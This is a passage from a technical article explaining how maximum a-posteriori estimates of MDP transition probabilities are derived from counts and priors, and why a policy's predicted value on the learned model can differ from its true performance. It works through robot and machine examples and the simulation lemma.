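# Maximum a-posteriori estimates of Markov decision processes and why policies look better on them than they are

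## A policy has one value on the learned model and another on the true process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step, where the results of its actions are partly random. Researchers use MDPs to plan robot movements, choose medical treatments, route vehicles, and check whether a controller is safe enough to deploy. An MDP specifies the probability of each next situation given the current situation and the action taken. These probabilities are usually unknown, so engineers estimate them from a limited record of observed transitions. One common method uses the maximum a-posteriori (MAP) estimate of each probability, which is its most probable value given the record and some prior assumption. A planning program then finds the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, in the estimated process and computes how well that policy should perform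 there.

A policy's value in the estimated process is often higher than its value in the real one. The two values are equal when the estimated probabilities are exact.

### States, actions and value

The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines an MDP by a finite set of states $S$ with one initial state, a finite set of actions $A$, a transition function $P$ and a reward function $R$. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it receives the reward $R(s,a)$, and the process moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$. For each pair of state and action, these probabilities add up to one. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

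A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. It may use the whole history and may randomise, but for the two objectives below there is always an optimal policy that assigns one fixed action to each state, so $\pi(s)$ can stand for the action taken in $s$. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state by chance alone.

The value of a policy is a single number that sums up how well this chain does. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, call discounted reward the most common objective. It is the expected sum of all future rewards, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ below one:

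$$V^{\pi}_M(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the value. The sum runs over infinitely many steps, but nobody has to add them up, because the value of a state depends on the values of its successors in a simple way, known as the Bellman equation:

$$V^{\pi}_M(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,\pi(s),s')\, V^{\pi}_M(s').$$

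The other objective is reachability, the probability that the agent eventually arrives in a set of target states. It needs neither rewards nor a discount. Target states have value 1, states from which the agent can no longer reach the target have value 0, and every other state has the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. Safety requirements often add that the agent must not enter a bad state, such as a collision or a trap, before reaching the target. The same equation covers this case if bad states also have value 0.

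Value iteration finds the best policy by starting with a rough guess at each state's value and improving it repeatedly. For each state, it computes the right-hand side of the equation for every action and keeps the largest result as the new value. It repeats this until the values converge. The best policy then takes the action that gives the largest result in each state.

### Why planners want a single MDP with exact probabilities

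Every step of value iteration multiplies successor values by transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$ and compares the totals. If one of those probabilities is unknown, the comparison can't be made. For example, an action that succeeds with probability 0.8 is better than one that succeeds with probability $p$ only if $p$ is below 0.8. Model checking, the automated verification of a model against a formal requirement, also requires these probabilities. For a fixed policy, it computes the value of the resulting Markov chain, so a verdict such as "the robot reaches its goal with probability at least 0.9" is only as reliable as the probabilities used to compute it.

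When the probabilities of an MDP are known exactly, methods such as value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming solve it efficiently (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*). The problem can become much harder when the planner considers several candidate sets of probabilities. If one set is true throughout, finding the policy with the best average value across the candidates is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size.

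So there is a strong practical reason to fill in one estimate per transition and give the result to standard software. A plug-in policy is one that is optimal on a single estimated MDP treated as if it were true. The main alternative is an uncertain MDP, which allows each probability to lie anywhere in a given set. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes exact knowledge of the probabilities as "rarely realistic in practice", and standard software cannot distinguish estimated probabilities from exact ones.

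### Randomness and ignorance

The outcome of an action can be uncertain because the process is random or because we lack knowledge about it, and only the lack of knowledge can make a predicted value wrong. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, illustrate both with a self-driving car. If the car applies the same force to its wheels many times, it will not reach exactly the same speed each time, because of many small effects that no one can realistically track. This randomness in the process itself is aleatoric uncertainty. If the engineers know only that the car weighs between 950 and 1,050 kg, their lack of knowledge is epistemic uncertainty, which a better scale would reduce.

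The transition probabilities in an MDP describe randomness. Ignorance of those probabilities is a separate source of uncertainty. If an action succeeds nine times in ten, the success rate observed over 20 independent tries typically misses the true rate by about 7 percentage points, and over 2,000 tries by less than one. The extra data remove most of the ignorance, but the action still fails one time in ten. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives a similar example from Tetris, where the shape of the next piece stays random even for someone who knows the game's probabilities perfectly.

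A value is an expectation, so it averages over the randomness. If a policy reaches its goal with probability 0.93 and the model gives 0.93, the robot will still fail in about 7 runs out of 100, and those failures are not evidence against the prediction. The prediction is wrong only if the model is wrong. Russel (2019), in *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning*, lists several causes of model error, including corrupted data, noisy collection and overlooked factors, and adds that even a clean sample may misrepresent the true probabilities because it is finite. This last cause is the most basic, since it remains even when the engineers make no mistakes.

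### Performance, predicted value and estimation error

Some vocabulary makes the comparison precise. The true MDP, $M$, is the unknown process that generates the data and on which the policy will run. The learned model, $\hat M$, is whatever the engineers build from the data. The value of a policy on the true MDP is its performance, and its value on the learned model is its predicted value. Where the learned model is a set of MDPs, the predicted value is the policy's worst value over the set. The estimation error is the difference:

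$$\text{estimation error} = V^{\pi}_{\hat M} - V^{\pi}_{M}.$$

Suilen, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, measure learning methods by both performance and estimation error. They could compute both exactly because they wrote the test environments and so knew the true probabilities. An engineer with a real robot cannot compute the performance and has to rely on the predicted value or on trial runs.

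When the objective is to maximise something, a positive error means that the policy does worse than predicted, so the prediction was overoptimistic. A prediction that does not exceed the policy's actual performance is conservative. Suilen and colleagues want errors close to zero, but they reject a method whose errors are positive, because its predicted value is then not a lower bound on what the policy achieves. This rule is sensible for someone who has to certify a minimum level of safety, though someone who only wants a good policy has less reason to insist on it.

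When the objective is to minimise a cost, an overoptimistic prediction is too low, so the estimation error is negative. The Chain Problem, one of the test environments, is an example. The agent has to reach the end of a chain of 30 states, and every action costs 1. The best action moves it one state forward with probability 0.95 and returns it to the start with probability 0.05. If the agent always takes this action, it needs about 68.5 steps on average to get from the first state to the last, so the true expected cost is about 68.5. If a learned model put the probability of moving forward at 0.97, the predicted cost would be about 47.3 and the estimation error about −21.2. A conservative prediction of a cost is one that is not below the true cost.

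### A good policy can come with a bad prediction

How good a policy is and how accurately the model predicts its value are separate questions. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, $a$ and $b$, whose true probabilities of reaching the target are 0.90 and 0.60. Two teams learn models from different data, and each takes the action that looks better on its own model.

| | Estimate for $a$ | Estimate for $b$ | Action chosen | Predicted value | Performance | Estimation error |
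|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 0.70 | 0.50 | $a$ | 0.70 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| Second team | 0.50 | 0.60 | $b$ | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The first team has the best possible policy, although its prediction is off by 0.20. The second team predicts its policy's success rate perfectly, but that policy succeeds a third less often than the best possible one. Trial runs would not reveal the second team's mistake, because it concerns action $a$, which the policy never takes, so the policy would perform exactly as predicted.

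Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where a program must learn from a fixed record without further trials, score the accuracy of predictions separately from the quality of the choice. *Regret* is the performance of the best available policy minus that of the chosen one, here 0 for the first team and 0.30 for the second. *Absolute error* is the size of the gap between a policy's predicted and actual performance. *π2vec* (2023) uses a normalised form of absolute error for policy evaluation, and regret and rank correlation for policy selection. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which deals with healthcare, omits squared error because estimates used only for selection need to correlate with true performance but need not match it. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that zero absolute error would mean a perfect ranking.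 But this requires correct predictions for all the policies under comparison. A correct prediction for the chosen policy alone, as the second team had, does not guarantee low regret.

Both kinds of gap occur in practice. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tests four types of robot policy both in a learned simulator and on real hardware, using four manipulation tasks with 20 starting configurations each. Scores in the simulator were slightly too high but correlated strongly with the real ones, so the simulator was still useful for picking good candidates. The test was fairly easy, since the starting configurations came from the simulator's training distribution. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), the error tends to go the other way. Policies computed from interval models, which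 give a range for each probability, tended to do better on the exact model than predicted. A policy can beat a cautious prediction and still be poor, but in two of the test environments the predictions were already close to the best value obtainable with exact probabilities, so a policy that did at least as well as predicted must have been close to optimal.

A third quantity, the distance between the learned probabilities and the true ones, is easy to confuse with these two. Suilen and colleagues record it separately as "model error". It doesn't reliably show how well a policy performs. A team that estimated $a$ at 0.50 and $b$ at 0.20 would be further from the truth than the second team but would still choose the right action. According to *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lambert and colleagues found a similar problem in larger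 learned models in 2020, where predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the resulting policies' rewards. They attributed this to a difference in aims, since training fits the model to the observed transitions while planning looks for high reward.

### The robot and the shortcut

We can work out an example with one unknown probability by hand. A robot can take two routes to a goal. The detour gets it there with probability 0.93, which its engineers know exactly. The shortcut contains a trap, and the robot falls into it with an unknown probability $q$. If it avoids the trap, it reaches the goal. The objective is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal, and the two policies are "take the detour" and "take the shortcut".

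The detour has value 0.93 on the true MDP and on any model the engineers might build, so its estimation error is always zero. The shortcut has performance $1 - q$, so it is the better route exactly when $q$ is below 0.07. To estimate $q$, the engineers have sent the robot down the shortcut in 20 independent trials and counted how often it fell into the trap.

In version A of the example, the true trap probability is 0.05, so the shortcut succeeds with probability 0.95 and is slightly better than the detour. In version B, the trap probability is 0.15, so the shortcut succeeds with probability 0.85 and is clearly worse than the detour. The engineers do not know which version they face and have only the number of traps in 20 tries as evidence.

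## How MAP estimation turns transition counts into one MDP

The engineers in the shortcut example have a count of traps in 20 trials and need a single value for $q$. A realistic MDP has many such unknowns, but MAP estimation handles each state-action pair separately, so we only need to derive the estimate for one pair.

### Likelihood, prior and posterior

The data are trajectories, which record the states the agent visited and the actions it took. The Markov assumption lets Suilen and colleagues split each trajectory into independent experiments, in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the process moves to some successor. For a given pair $(s, a)$, let $s_1, \dots, s_m$ be the possible successors, $N$ the number of times the agent took $a$ in $s$, and $k_i$ the number of times the process then moved to $s_i$. Suilen and colleagues assume the engineers know which transitions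 are possible, so only the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$ are unknown.

For given probabilities, the chance of obtaining exactly these counts follows the multinomial formula:

$$\Pr(k_1,\dots,k_m \mid p) = \frac{N!}{k_1!\cdots k_m!}\prod_{i=1}^m p_i^{k_i}.$$

With the counts fixed, this expression is a function of $p$ called the likelihood. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the $p$ that maximizes it, which is the observed frequency $k_i/N$. This estimate is undefined for an action that nobody has tried.

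MAP estimation also uses a prior, a distribution that expresses what the engineers believe about $p$ before they see data. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, a density over all lists of $m$ probabilities that add up to one:

$$\mathrm{Dir}(p \mid \alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m) \propto \prod_{i=1}^m p_i^{\alpha_i-1}.$$

The engineers choose the positive numbers $\alpha_i$. If they are all 1, the density is the same everywhere. This flat prior is a common choice for people without prior knowledge, according to *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026). If the $\alpha_i$ are equal and larger than 1, the density peaks where all successors are equally likely, and the peak gets sharper as the $\alpha_i$ grow. If they are below 1, the density is highest near the edges, where some probabilities are close to zero.

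Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. Both are products of powers of the $p_i$, so the exponents add up:

$$\text{posterior} \propto \prod_{i=1}^m p_i^{\alpha_i+k_i-1}.$$

This posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters $\alpha_i + k_i$. Statisticians call a prior conjugate when its posterior stays in the same family. Conjugacy makes learning a matter of counting, since each observed move to $s_i$ adds 1 to the $i$-th parameter. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) calls the parameters a count vector. With only two successors, the Dirichlet distribution is the Beta distribution.

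### The highest point of the posterior

The posterior covers every possible list of probabilities. MAP estimation keeps only the mode, the point where the density is highest. To find it, take the logarithm of the posterior and maximise $\sum_i (\alpha_i+k_i-1)\log p_i$, with the $p_i$ adding up to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one successor to another cannot increase the sum, so the ratio $(\alpha_i+k_i-1)/p_i$ must be the same for every successor. Each $p_i$ is therefore proportional to $\alpha_i+k_i-1$, and dividing by the total gives

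$$\tilde p_i = \frac{\alpha_i+k_i-1}{\sum_{j}\alpha_j+N-m}.$$

The published versions of this formula are easy to misread. The appendix by Suilen and colleagues and *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) both print it as $(\alpha_i-1)/(\sum_j\alpha_j-m)$, with no counts. In both papers, the $\alpha_i$ are the posterior parameters, which already include the counts. A programmer who inserted the prior parameters instead would get an estimate that stayed the same however much data came in, such as 9/18 for two successors with each $\alpha_i = 10$.

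*Artificial Rosetta Stone* (2026), a paper on reconstructing Indian raga melodies with Markov models, specifies that the formula holds when every posterior parameter exceeds 1. The mode then lies in the interior, and every successor gets a positive probability. If one parameter is exactly 1 and the others are larger, the formula still works, but the mode lies on the boundary and that successor gets probability 0. If a parameter is below 1, the density grows without limit as the corresponding probability $p_i$ approaches 0, so there is no mode.

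This last case can occur with the Jeffreys prior, which sets every $\alpha_i$ to 1/2. If the robot fell into no traps in 20 trials, the MAP formula with this prior would give the trap a probability of $-0.5/19$. *Bayesian κ-Explorer for Minimax Model Estimation in MDPs* (2026) calls the Jeffreys prior a classical choice and uses the posterior mean, which always exists. With a flat prior and no data, every $p$ is equally good, the formula gives 0/0, and the program needs some other rule for untried actions.

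The MAP model combines the estimated transition probabilities for every state-action pair with the known states, actions and rewards. It is an ordinary MDP that standard planning software can solve.

### How far the prior moves an estimate

The posterior mean, the main alternative to the mode, averages $p_i$ over the posterior, which gives $(\alpha_i+k_i)/(\sum_j\alpha_j+N)$. With a flat prior, the MAP estimate is $k_i/N$, the same as maximum likelihood, and the posterior mean is slightly closer to equal probabilities.

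Suilen and colleagues used $\alpha_i = 10$ for MAP in their experiments. With two successors, the MAP estimate of the probability of reaching one of them is then $(9+k)/(18+N)$, where $k$ is the number of times it was reached in $N$ trials. The prior has the same effect as 18 imaginary trials split evenly between the two successors. The table shows the estimates for a successor with true probability 0.2 when the data match that rate exactly.

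| Trials | Occurrences | Maximum likelihood | MAP, $\alpha_i=1$ | Mean, $\alpha_i=1$ | MAP, $\alpha_i=10$ | Mean, $\alpha_i=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.393 | 0.400 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.246 | 0.250 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.205 | 0.206 |

After 10 perfectly representative trials, the MAP estimate with $\alpha_i = 10$ is still almost twice the true value. The choice of prior matters far more here than the choice between mode and mean.

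*EUBRL* (2025) proves a formula for the posterior mean that explains the pattern, and the same algebra works for the mode. Write $n_0 = \sum_j\alpha_j - m$ for the number of imaginary trials and $\tilde p_i^{\,0}$ for the estimate before any data. For $N>0$ and $n_0>0$,

$$\tilde p_i - p_i = \frac{N}{N+n_0}\left(\frac{k_i}{N}-p_i\right)+\frac{n_0}{N+n_0}\left(\tilde p_i^{\,0}-p_i\right).$$

The first term is the sampling error and the second is the error from the prior. In the row with 10 trials, the sample frequency equals the true probability, so the first term is zero. The prior's error is $0.5-0.2=0.3$ and its weight is 18/28, which gives the whole discrepancy of 0.193.

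A stronger prior reduces the first term and increases the weight of the second. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count the reduction as an advantage of Bayesian methods, because a few unlucky data points can no longer move the estimate far from the truth. The trade is good when the prior is roughly right, as a symmetric prior is for a coin, but a symmetric prior is badly wrong for an event that happens one time in twenty.

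The number of imaginary trials also grows with the number of successors. In Suilen and colleagues' Grid World test, a robot moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.55 and in each of the other three with probability 0.15. With four successors and $\alpha_i=10$, the prior adds 36 imaginary trials. Suppose that 40 real trials match the true rates exactly, with 22 moves in the chosen direction and 6 in each of the others. The MAP estimates are then 0.408 and 0.197, so the robot moves in an unintended direction with probability 0.59 in the model, compared with 0.45 in reality.

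A symmetric prior makes rare outcomes look more common than they are. If the rare outcome is a trap, the model is too pessimistic. In one version of the Betting Game, another of the test environments, the rare outcome is a win, with probability 0.2, so the model is too optimistic about betting.

Anyone comparing published results should check which estimate each paper computes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its MAP estimate as maximum likelihood with some additive smoothing, meaning that it adds a constant to each count. This description fits the posterior mean equally well, because the mode adds $\alpha_i-1$ to each count and the mean adds $\alpha_i$. *Artificial Rosetta Stone* warns against calling the mean "MAP" without checking the difference.

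### Outcomes that the data do not contain

Suppose the robot takes the shortcut 20 times and never falls into the trap. With a flat prior, the posterior density of $q$ is $21(1-q)^{20}$, which is highest at $q=0$. The MAP estimate is therefore 0, and under the MAP model the shortcut always succeeds. The true success rate is 0.95 in version A and 0.85 in version B, so the model overestimates it by 0.05 or 0.15. The probability of 20 trials without a fall is about 36% in version A and about 4% in version B.

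The posterior mean of $q$ is 1/22, or about 0.045, which is higher than the peak. The posterior also gives a probability of about 22% that $q$ is above 0.07, where the detour becomes the better route. The planning program receives only the value of $q$ at the peak.

The next table gives the shortcut's predicted success rate for different numbers of traps, and the route the engineers would choose, given that the detour succeeds with probability 0.93.

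| Traps in 20 trials | MAP, $\alpha_i=1$ | Mean, $\alpha_i=1$ | MAP, $\alpha_i=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000, shortcut | 0.955, shortcut | 0.763, detour |
| 1 | 0.950, shortcut | 0.909, detour | 0.737, detour |
| 2 | 0.900, detour | 0.864, detour | 0.711, detour |

After one trap, the flat-prior mode and the flat-prior mean lead to different routes. The mode gives the better choice in version A and the mean in version B. With $\alpha_i=10$, both estimates lead to the detour whatever happens in the 20 trials. The detour is the right choice in version B but slightly wrong in version A. Even if the robot fell into the trap in exactly 5% of trials, the engineers would need more than 387 trials before the model favoured the shortcut.

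An estimate of exactly zero is a different kind of error from one that is slightly too low, because it removes the transition from the model. If the only way into a trap is through that transition, a model checker will report that the robot can never enter the trap, even though the engineers knew from the start that the transition exists. Such estimates are not unusual. If an action has ten equally likely successors, 20 trials will miss 1.2 of them on average.

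Suilen and colleagues rule this out in their interval models by keeping the lower bound above zero for any transition they know to be possible. In their experiments this bound starts at 0.0001, and their Bayesian update rule can lower it but never to zero. In a MAP model, any prior with all $\alpha_i$ above 1 also keeps every known transition, but it causes the distortion shown in the tables above.

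### Four trials and four hundred can give the same number

With a flat prior, an action that succeeds in 2 of 4 trials and one that succeeds in 200 of 400 both get an estimate of 0.5. But the central 95% of the posterior runs from about 0.15 to 0.85 after 4 trials, and from about 0.45 to 0.55 after 400. The MAP model contains only 0.5 for each action, so someone who receives only the model can't tell which estimate is more reliable.

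A stronger prior pulls estimates based on few trials closer to equal probabilities, but different counts can still produce the same estimate. With $\alpha_i=10$ and two successors, 2 occurrences in 10 trials and 13 occurrences in 38 trials both give 0.393.

The missing information is easy to keep, because it is just the counts. *Bayesian κ-Explorer for Minimax Model Estimation in MDPs* stores the posterior variance along with the posterior mean and uses the variance to decide where to collect more data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same MAP estimate as above, notes that the estimate leaves out uncertainty, and uses the number of trials to widen it into an interval.

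### The mode depends on the choice of coordinates

The MAP estimate of a continuous quantity is the mode of its posterior, meaning the value with the highest density, or probability per unit of length. Calling it the "most probable value" is loose, because each exact value has probability zero. The density depends on the scale used to measure length, so changing the scale can move the mode.

MacKay (1998), in *Choice of Basis for Laplace Approximation*, examined this problem for models whose parameters are probabilities. He compared the usual coordinates, the probabilities themselves, with the softmax basis, which writes them as

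$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

and treats the $z_i$ as the unknowns. His main interest was the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the peak of a density, and he showed that the softmax basis can improve it.

With two outcomes, the effect on the mode can be worked out using a single number $z$, where $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A small step $dz$ changes $q$ by $q(1-q)\,dz$, so the density of $z$ is the density of $q$ multiplied by $q(1-q)$. If the posterior of $q$ is proportional to $q^{a-1}(1-q)^{b-1}$, the density of $z$ is proportional to $q^{a}(1-q)^{b}$. Its peak is at $q=a/(a+b)$, which is the posterior mean of $q$. For 20 trials without a trap, $a=1$ and $b=21$, and the MAP estimate moves from 0 to 1/22.

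The same holds for any number of successors. Changing to the softmax basis raises every exponent in the Dirichlet density by one, so the mode becomes $(\alpha_i+k_i)/(\sum_j\alpha_j+N)$. This mode exists even with a Jeffreys prior and unseen outcomes. Only the scale has changed, not the prior beliefs or the data. The maximum likelihood estimate stays the same because the likelihood is not a density over $p$, and the posterior mean of $p_i$ stays the same because it averages the same quantity over the same beliefs.

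Switching to the softmax basis has the same effect on the estimate as adding 1 to every $\alpha_i$ and keeping ordinary probabilities. The effect shrinks as data accumulate. For an outcome that never occurs, the flat-prior estimates in the two bases differ by 0.045 after 20 trials and by 0.0005 after 2,000. The 20-trial difference is more than twice the shortcut's advantage over the detour in version A, so the choice of basis can change which route the robot takes.

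## How errors in the probabilities change the value of a fixed policy

In the shortcut example, an error of 0.05 in the trap probability changes the predicted value by 0.05, because the robot passes the trap only once. Many policies bring the agent back to the same states repeatedly, so each estimated probability affects the value many times and a small error can have a large effect. To isolate this effect, suppose the engineers fixed the policy before they saw any data, so they cannot have picked it because it looked good on the model.

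### An exact formula for the estimation error

Let $P$ be the matrix whose row for state $s$ lists the true probabilities of the next states under the policy, and let $\hat P$ be the same matrix for the learned model. The vector $R$ lists the rewards, which the engineers know. If $V$ and $\hat V$ list the values of all states on the true MDP and on the learned model, the two Bellman equations are

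$$V = R + \gamma P V, \qquad \hat V = R + \gamma \hat P \hat V.$$

Subtract the equation for $V$ from the equation for $\hat V$, then add and subtract $\gamma P\hat V$:

$$\hat V - V = \gamma(\hat P - P)\hat V + \gamma P(\hat V - V).$$

So the error in a state has two parts: a fresh error from the wrong probabilities in that state, and the discounted average of the errors in the states that follow. Solving for $\hat V - V$ gives

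$$\hat V - V = \gamma\,(I-\gamma P)^{-1}(\hat P - P)\,\hat V,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

The product $(\hat P-P)\hat V$ is the amount by which the wrong probabilities change the average value of the next state. Each row of $\hat P - P$ adds up to zero, because a model that gives one successor too much probability must give others too little. Wrong probabilities therefore do not change this average where all successors have the same value.

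The factor $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$ equals $I+\gamma P+\gamma^2P^2+\dots$. Its entry for $s$ and $s'$ is the expected number of visits to $s'$ from a start in $s$, with a visit after $t$ steps counted as $\gamma^t$. The factor therefore weights the error introduced at each state by how often the policy visits that state in the true process, so errors in states that the policy never reaches have no weight. The remaining $\gamma$ discounts the value of the next state by one step.

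Jamieson's lecture slides for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning give the identity with the roles swapped, so the visits come from the learned model and the values from the true MDP. Both versions are exact, but an engineer can't evaluate either one because both contain the true probabilities.

### A one per cent error on a long path

Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it works, breaks down with probability 0.01 at each step, and earns nothing afterwards. Engineers who observe a working machine for 100 steps will see no breakdown with probability 0.37. If they see none, the MAP model with a flat prior gives breakdowns probability 0.

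With $\gamma=0.99$, a machine that never breaks down has value $1/(1-0.99)=100$. The real machine has value $1/(1-0.99\times0.99)$, or about 50.25. In the working state, the model's average next value is 100 instead of the correct 99, so each visit to that state adds an error of 1. The expected discounted number of visits is 50.25, and multiplying by $\gamma$ gives an estimation error of 49.75, so the identity accounts for the whole gap between the two values.

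In the model the machine always works, but the real machine is still working with probability 0.90 after 10 steps and 0.37 after 100. An error of one percentage point per step therefore grows to 63 points after 100 steps.

Something similar happens with reachability, which has no discount. If a robot must pass 20 traps in a row, each of which catches it with probability 0.01, it reaches the goal with probability 0.818. A model that estimates each trap's probability as 0.005 gives 0.905. The identity still holds with $\gamma=1$ if every run eventually ends, and the expected number of steps before the end replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$.

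### The simulation lemma

We can turn the identity into a bound that needs only the size of the errors. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and the absolute differences between $\hat P$ and $P$ add up to at most $\epsilon$ in every row. The model then moves at most $\epsilon/2$ of the probability from some successors to others. All values lie between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the fresh error in a state is at most $\epsilon R_{\max}/(2(1-\gamma))$. The discounted visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives

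$$|\hat V(s)-V(s)| \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon\,R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the number of steps at which an error can occur, and the other from how much a single error can change the value. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) also allows for wrong rewards. If each reward is off by at most $\epsilon_R$, the bound grows by $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$. This term has only one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because a wrong reward does not send the agent to the wrong state. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accordingly describes reward errors as less severe than transition errors.

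The result goes back to the simulation lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). Kearns and Singh needed it to decide how many trials make a state "known" in their algorithm for exploring an unknown MDP. Its original form differs from the modern bound. Let $N$ be the number of states, $T$ a horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps multiplied by a logarithmic factor, and $G$ the largest return possible in $T$ steps. If every reward and every individual transition probability is within the order of $(\eta/(NTG))^2$ of the truth, the value of every policy is within $\eta$ of its true value.

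Their proof considers whole paths of $T$ steps. They set aside paths that use a very improbable transition, since these contribute little to the value. On the other paths, each transition probability is off by a small percentage, at most a factor of $1\pm\Delta$, so the probability of the whole path is off by at most a factor of $(1\pm\Delta)^T$. This argument introduces the square in the accuracy requirement, which makes the number of trials grow with the fourth power of $NTG/\eta$. The modern bound needs an accuracy proportional to $\eta$ itself.

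Even the modern bound can be very loose, as in the machine example. The row error there is $\epsilon=0.02$, because the model gives "broken" 0.01 too little probability and "working" 0.01 too much.

| Discount factor | True value | Predicted value | Estimation error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 50.25 | 100 | 49.75 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 90.99 | 1,000 | 909 | 9,990 |

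In the last row, the bound is almost ten times the largest value any policy could have, so it gives no information. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why. The standard proof allows the model to misplace another $\epsilon/2$ of the probability at every step, even when it has already misplaced all of it. But a machine that has broken down cannot break down again. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the two processes still share after $t$ steps, which is at least $(1-\epsilon/2)^t$. With exact rewards between 0 and 1, this leads to

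$$|\hat V(s)-V(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon/2)}.$$

No tighter bound is possible from the same information, because the estimation error in a two-state process equals the new bound. The machine is that process with the true MDP and the model swapped, so the bound also equals the estimation error in every row of the table.

The standard bound is tight in its dependence on the horizon and the error only when the error is very small, where it agrees with Lobel and Parr's bound. Lobel and Parr call the standard bound a vast overestimate once $\epsilon$ exceeds $1-\gamma$. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) therefore goes too far when it cites them as evidence that the standard bound is tight in both quantities.

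### Unbiased probabilities can give a biased value

Both bounds limit the size of the error but not its sign. Even if the probabilities are correct on average, positive and negative errors in the value often do not cancel.

Suppose a process gives a reward of 1 per step and continues with probability $p$ after each step. Without a discount, its value is $1/(1-p)$. If the true $p$ is 0.9, the true value is 10. Suppose also that the estimate of $p$ is 0.85 in half of all possible datasets and 0.95 in the other half. This estimate is unbiased, because its average over datasets equals the true $p$. But the predicted values are 6.7 and 20, which average 13.3. The overestimate is larger than the underestimate because the value rises increasingly steeply as $p$ approaches 1.

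Now suppose the engineers have one dataset, which gives an estimate of 0.9 and leaves two equally likely values for the true probability, 0.85 and 0.95. The predicted value is 10, but the average of the possible true values is 13.3, so the prediction is too low on average. The curve is the same as before, but here the true probability varies and the estimate stays fixed.

To say that a prediction is "biased" is incomplete without specifying which of two averages is meant. The average over datasets keeps the true MDP fixed and covers the datasets the engineers could get by repeating the data collection. The average over possible true MDPs keeps the data fixed and weights each candidate MDP by its posterior probability.

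If the truths come from the prior, the same estimator cannot be too high on average over datasets for every truth and also too low on average over truths for every dataset, because averaging over both would have to give an error that is both positive and negative. The first calculation fits the observed frequency, which is also the flat-prior MAP estimate and is unbiased over datasets when the number of trials is fixed. The second fits the posterior mean, which is by definition the average of the possible truths. A MAP estimate with a stronger prior has neither property, because the prior pulls it towards equal probabilities.

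The same bias is pessimistic when the objective is to minimise a cost. If each step costs 1 instead of giving a reward of 1, the process becomes a waiting problem in which each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the expected cost is $1/p$. With a true success rate of 0.1 and estimates of 0.05 or 0.15, the predicted costs are 20 and 6.7. Their average is again 13.3, while the true cost is 10.

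| | Each step pays 1 | Each step costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over datasets | prediction too high, overoptimistic | prediction too high, pessimistic |
| Average over possible truths | prediction too low, pessimistic | prediction too low, overoptimistic |

The Chain Problem, where a failed move returns the agent to the start, behaves like the waiting problem. If all its states shared one estimate of the success probability, equally likely to be 0.93 or 0.97, the average predicted cost would be about 75, compared with a true cost of 68.5. So there is no general rule that plug-in predictions for a fixed policy are too optimistic.

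### Loops and the way the data were collected

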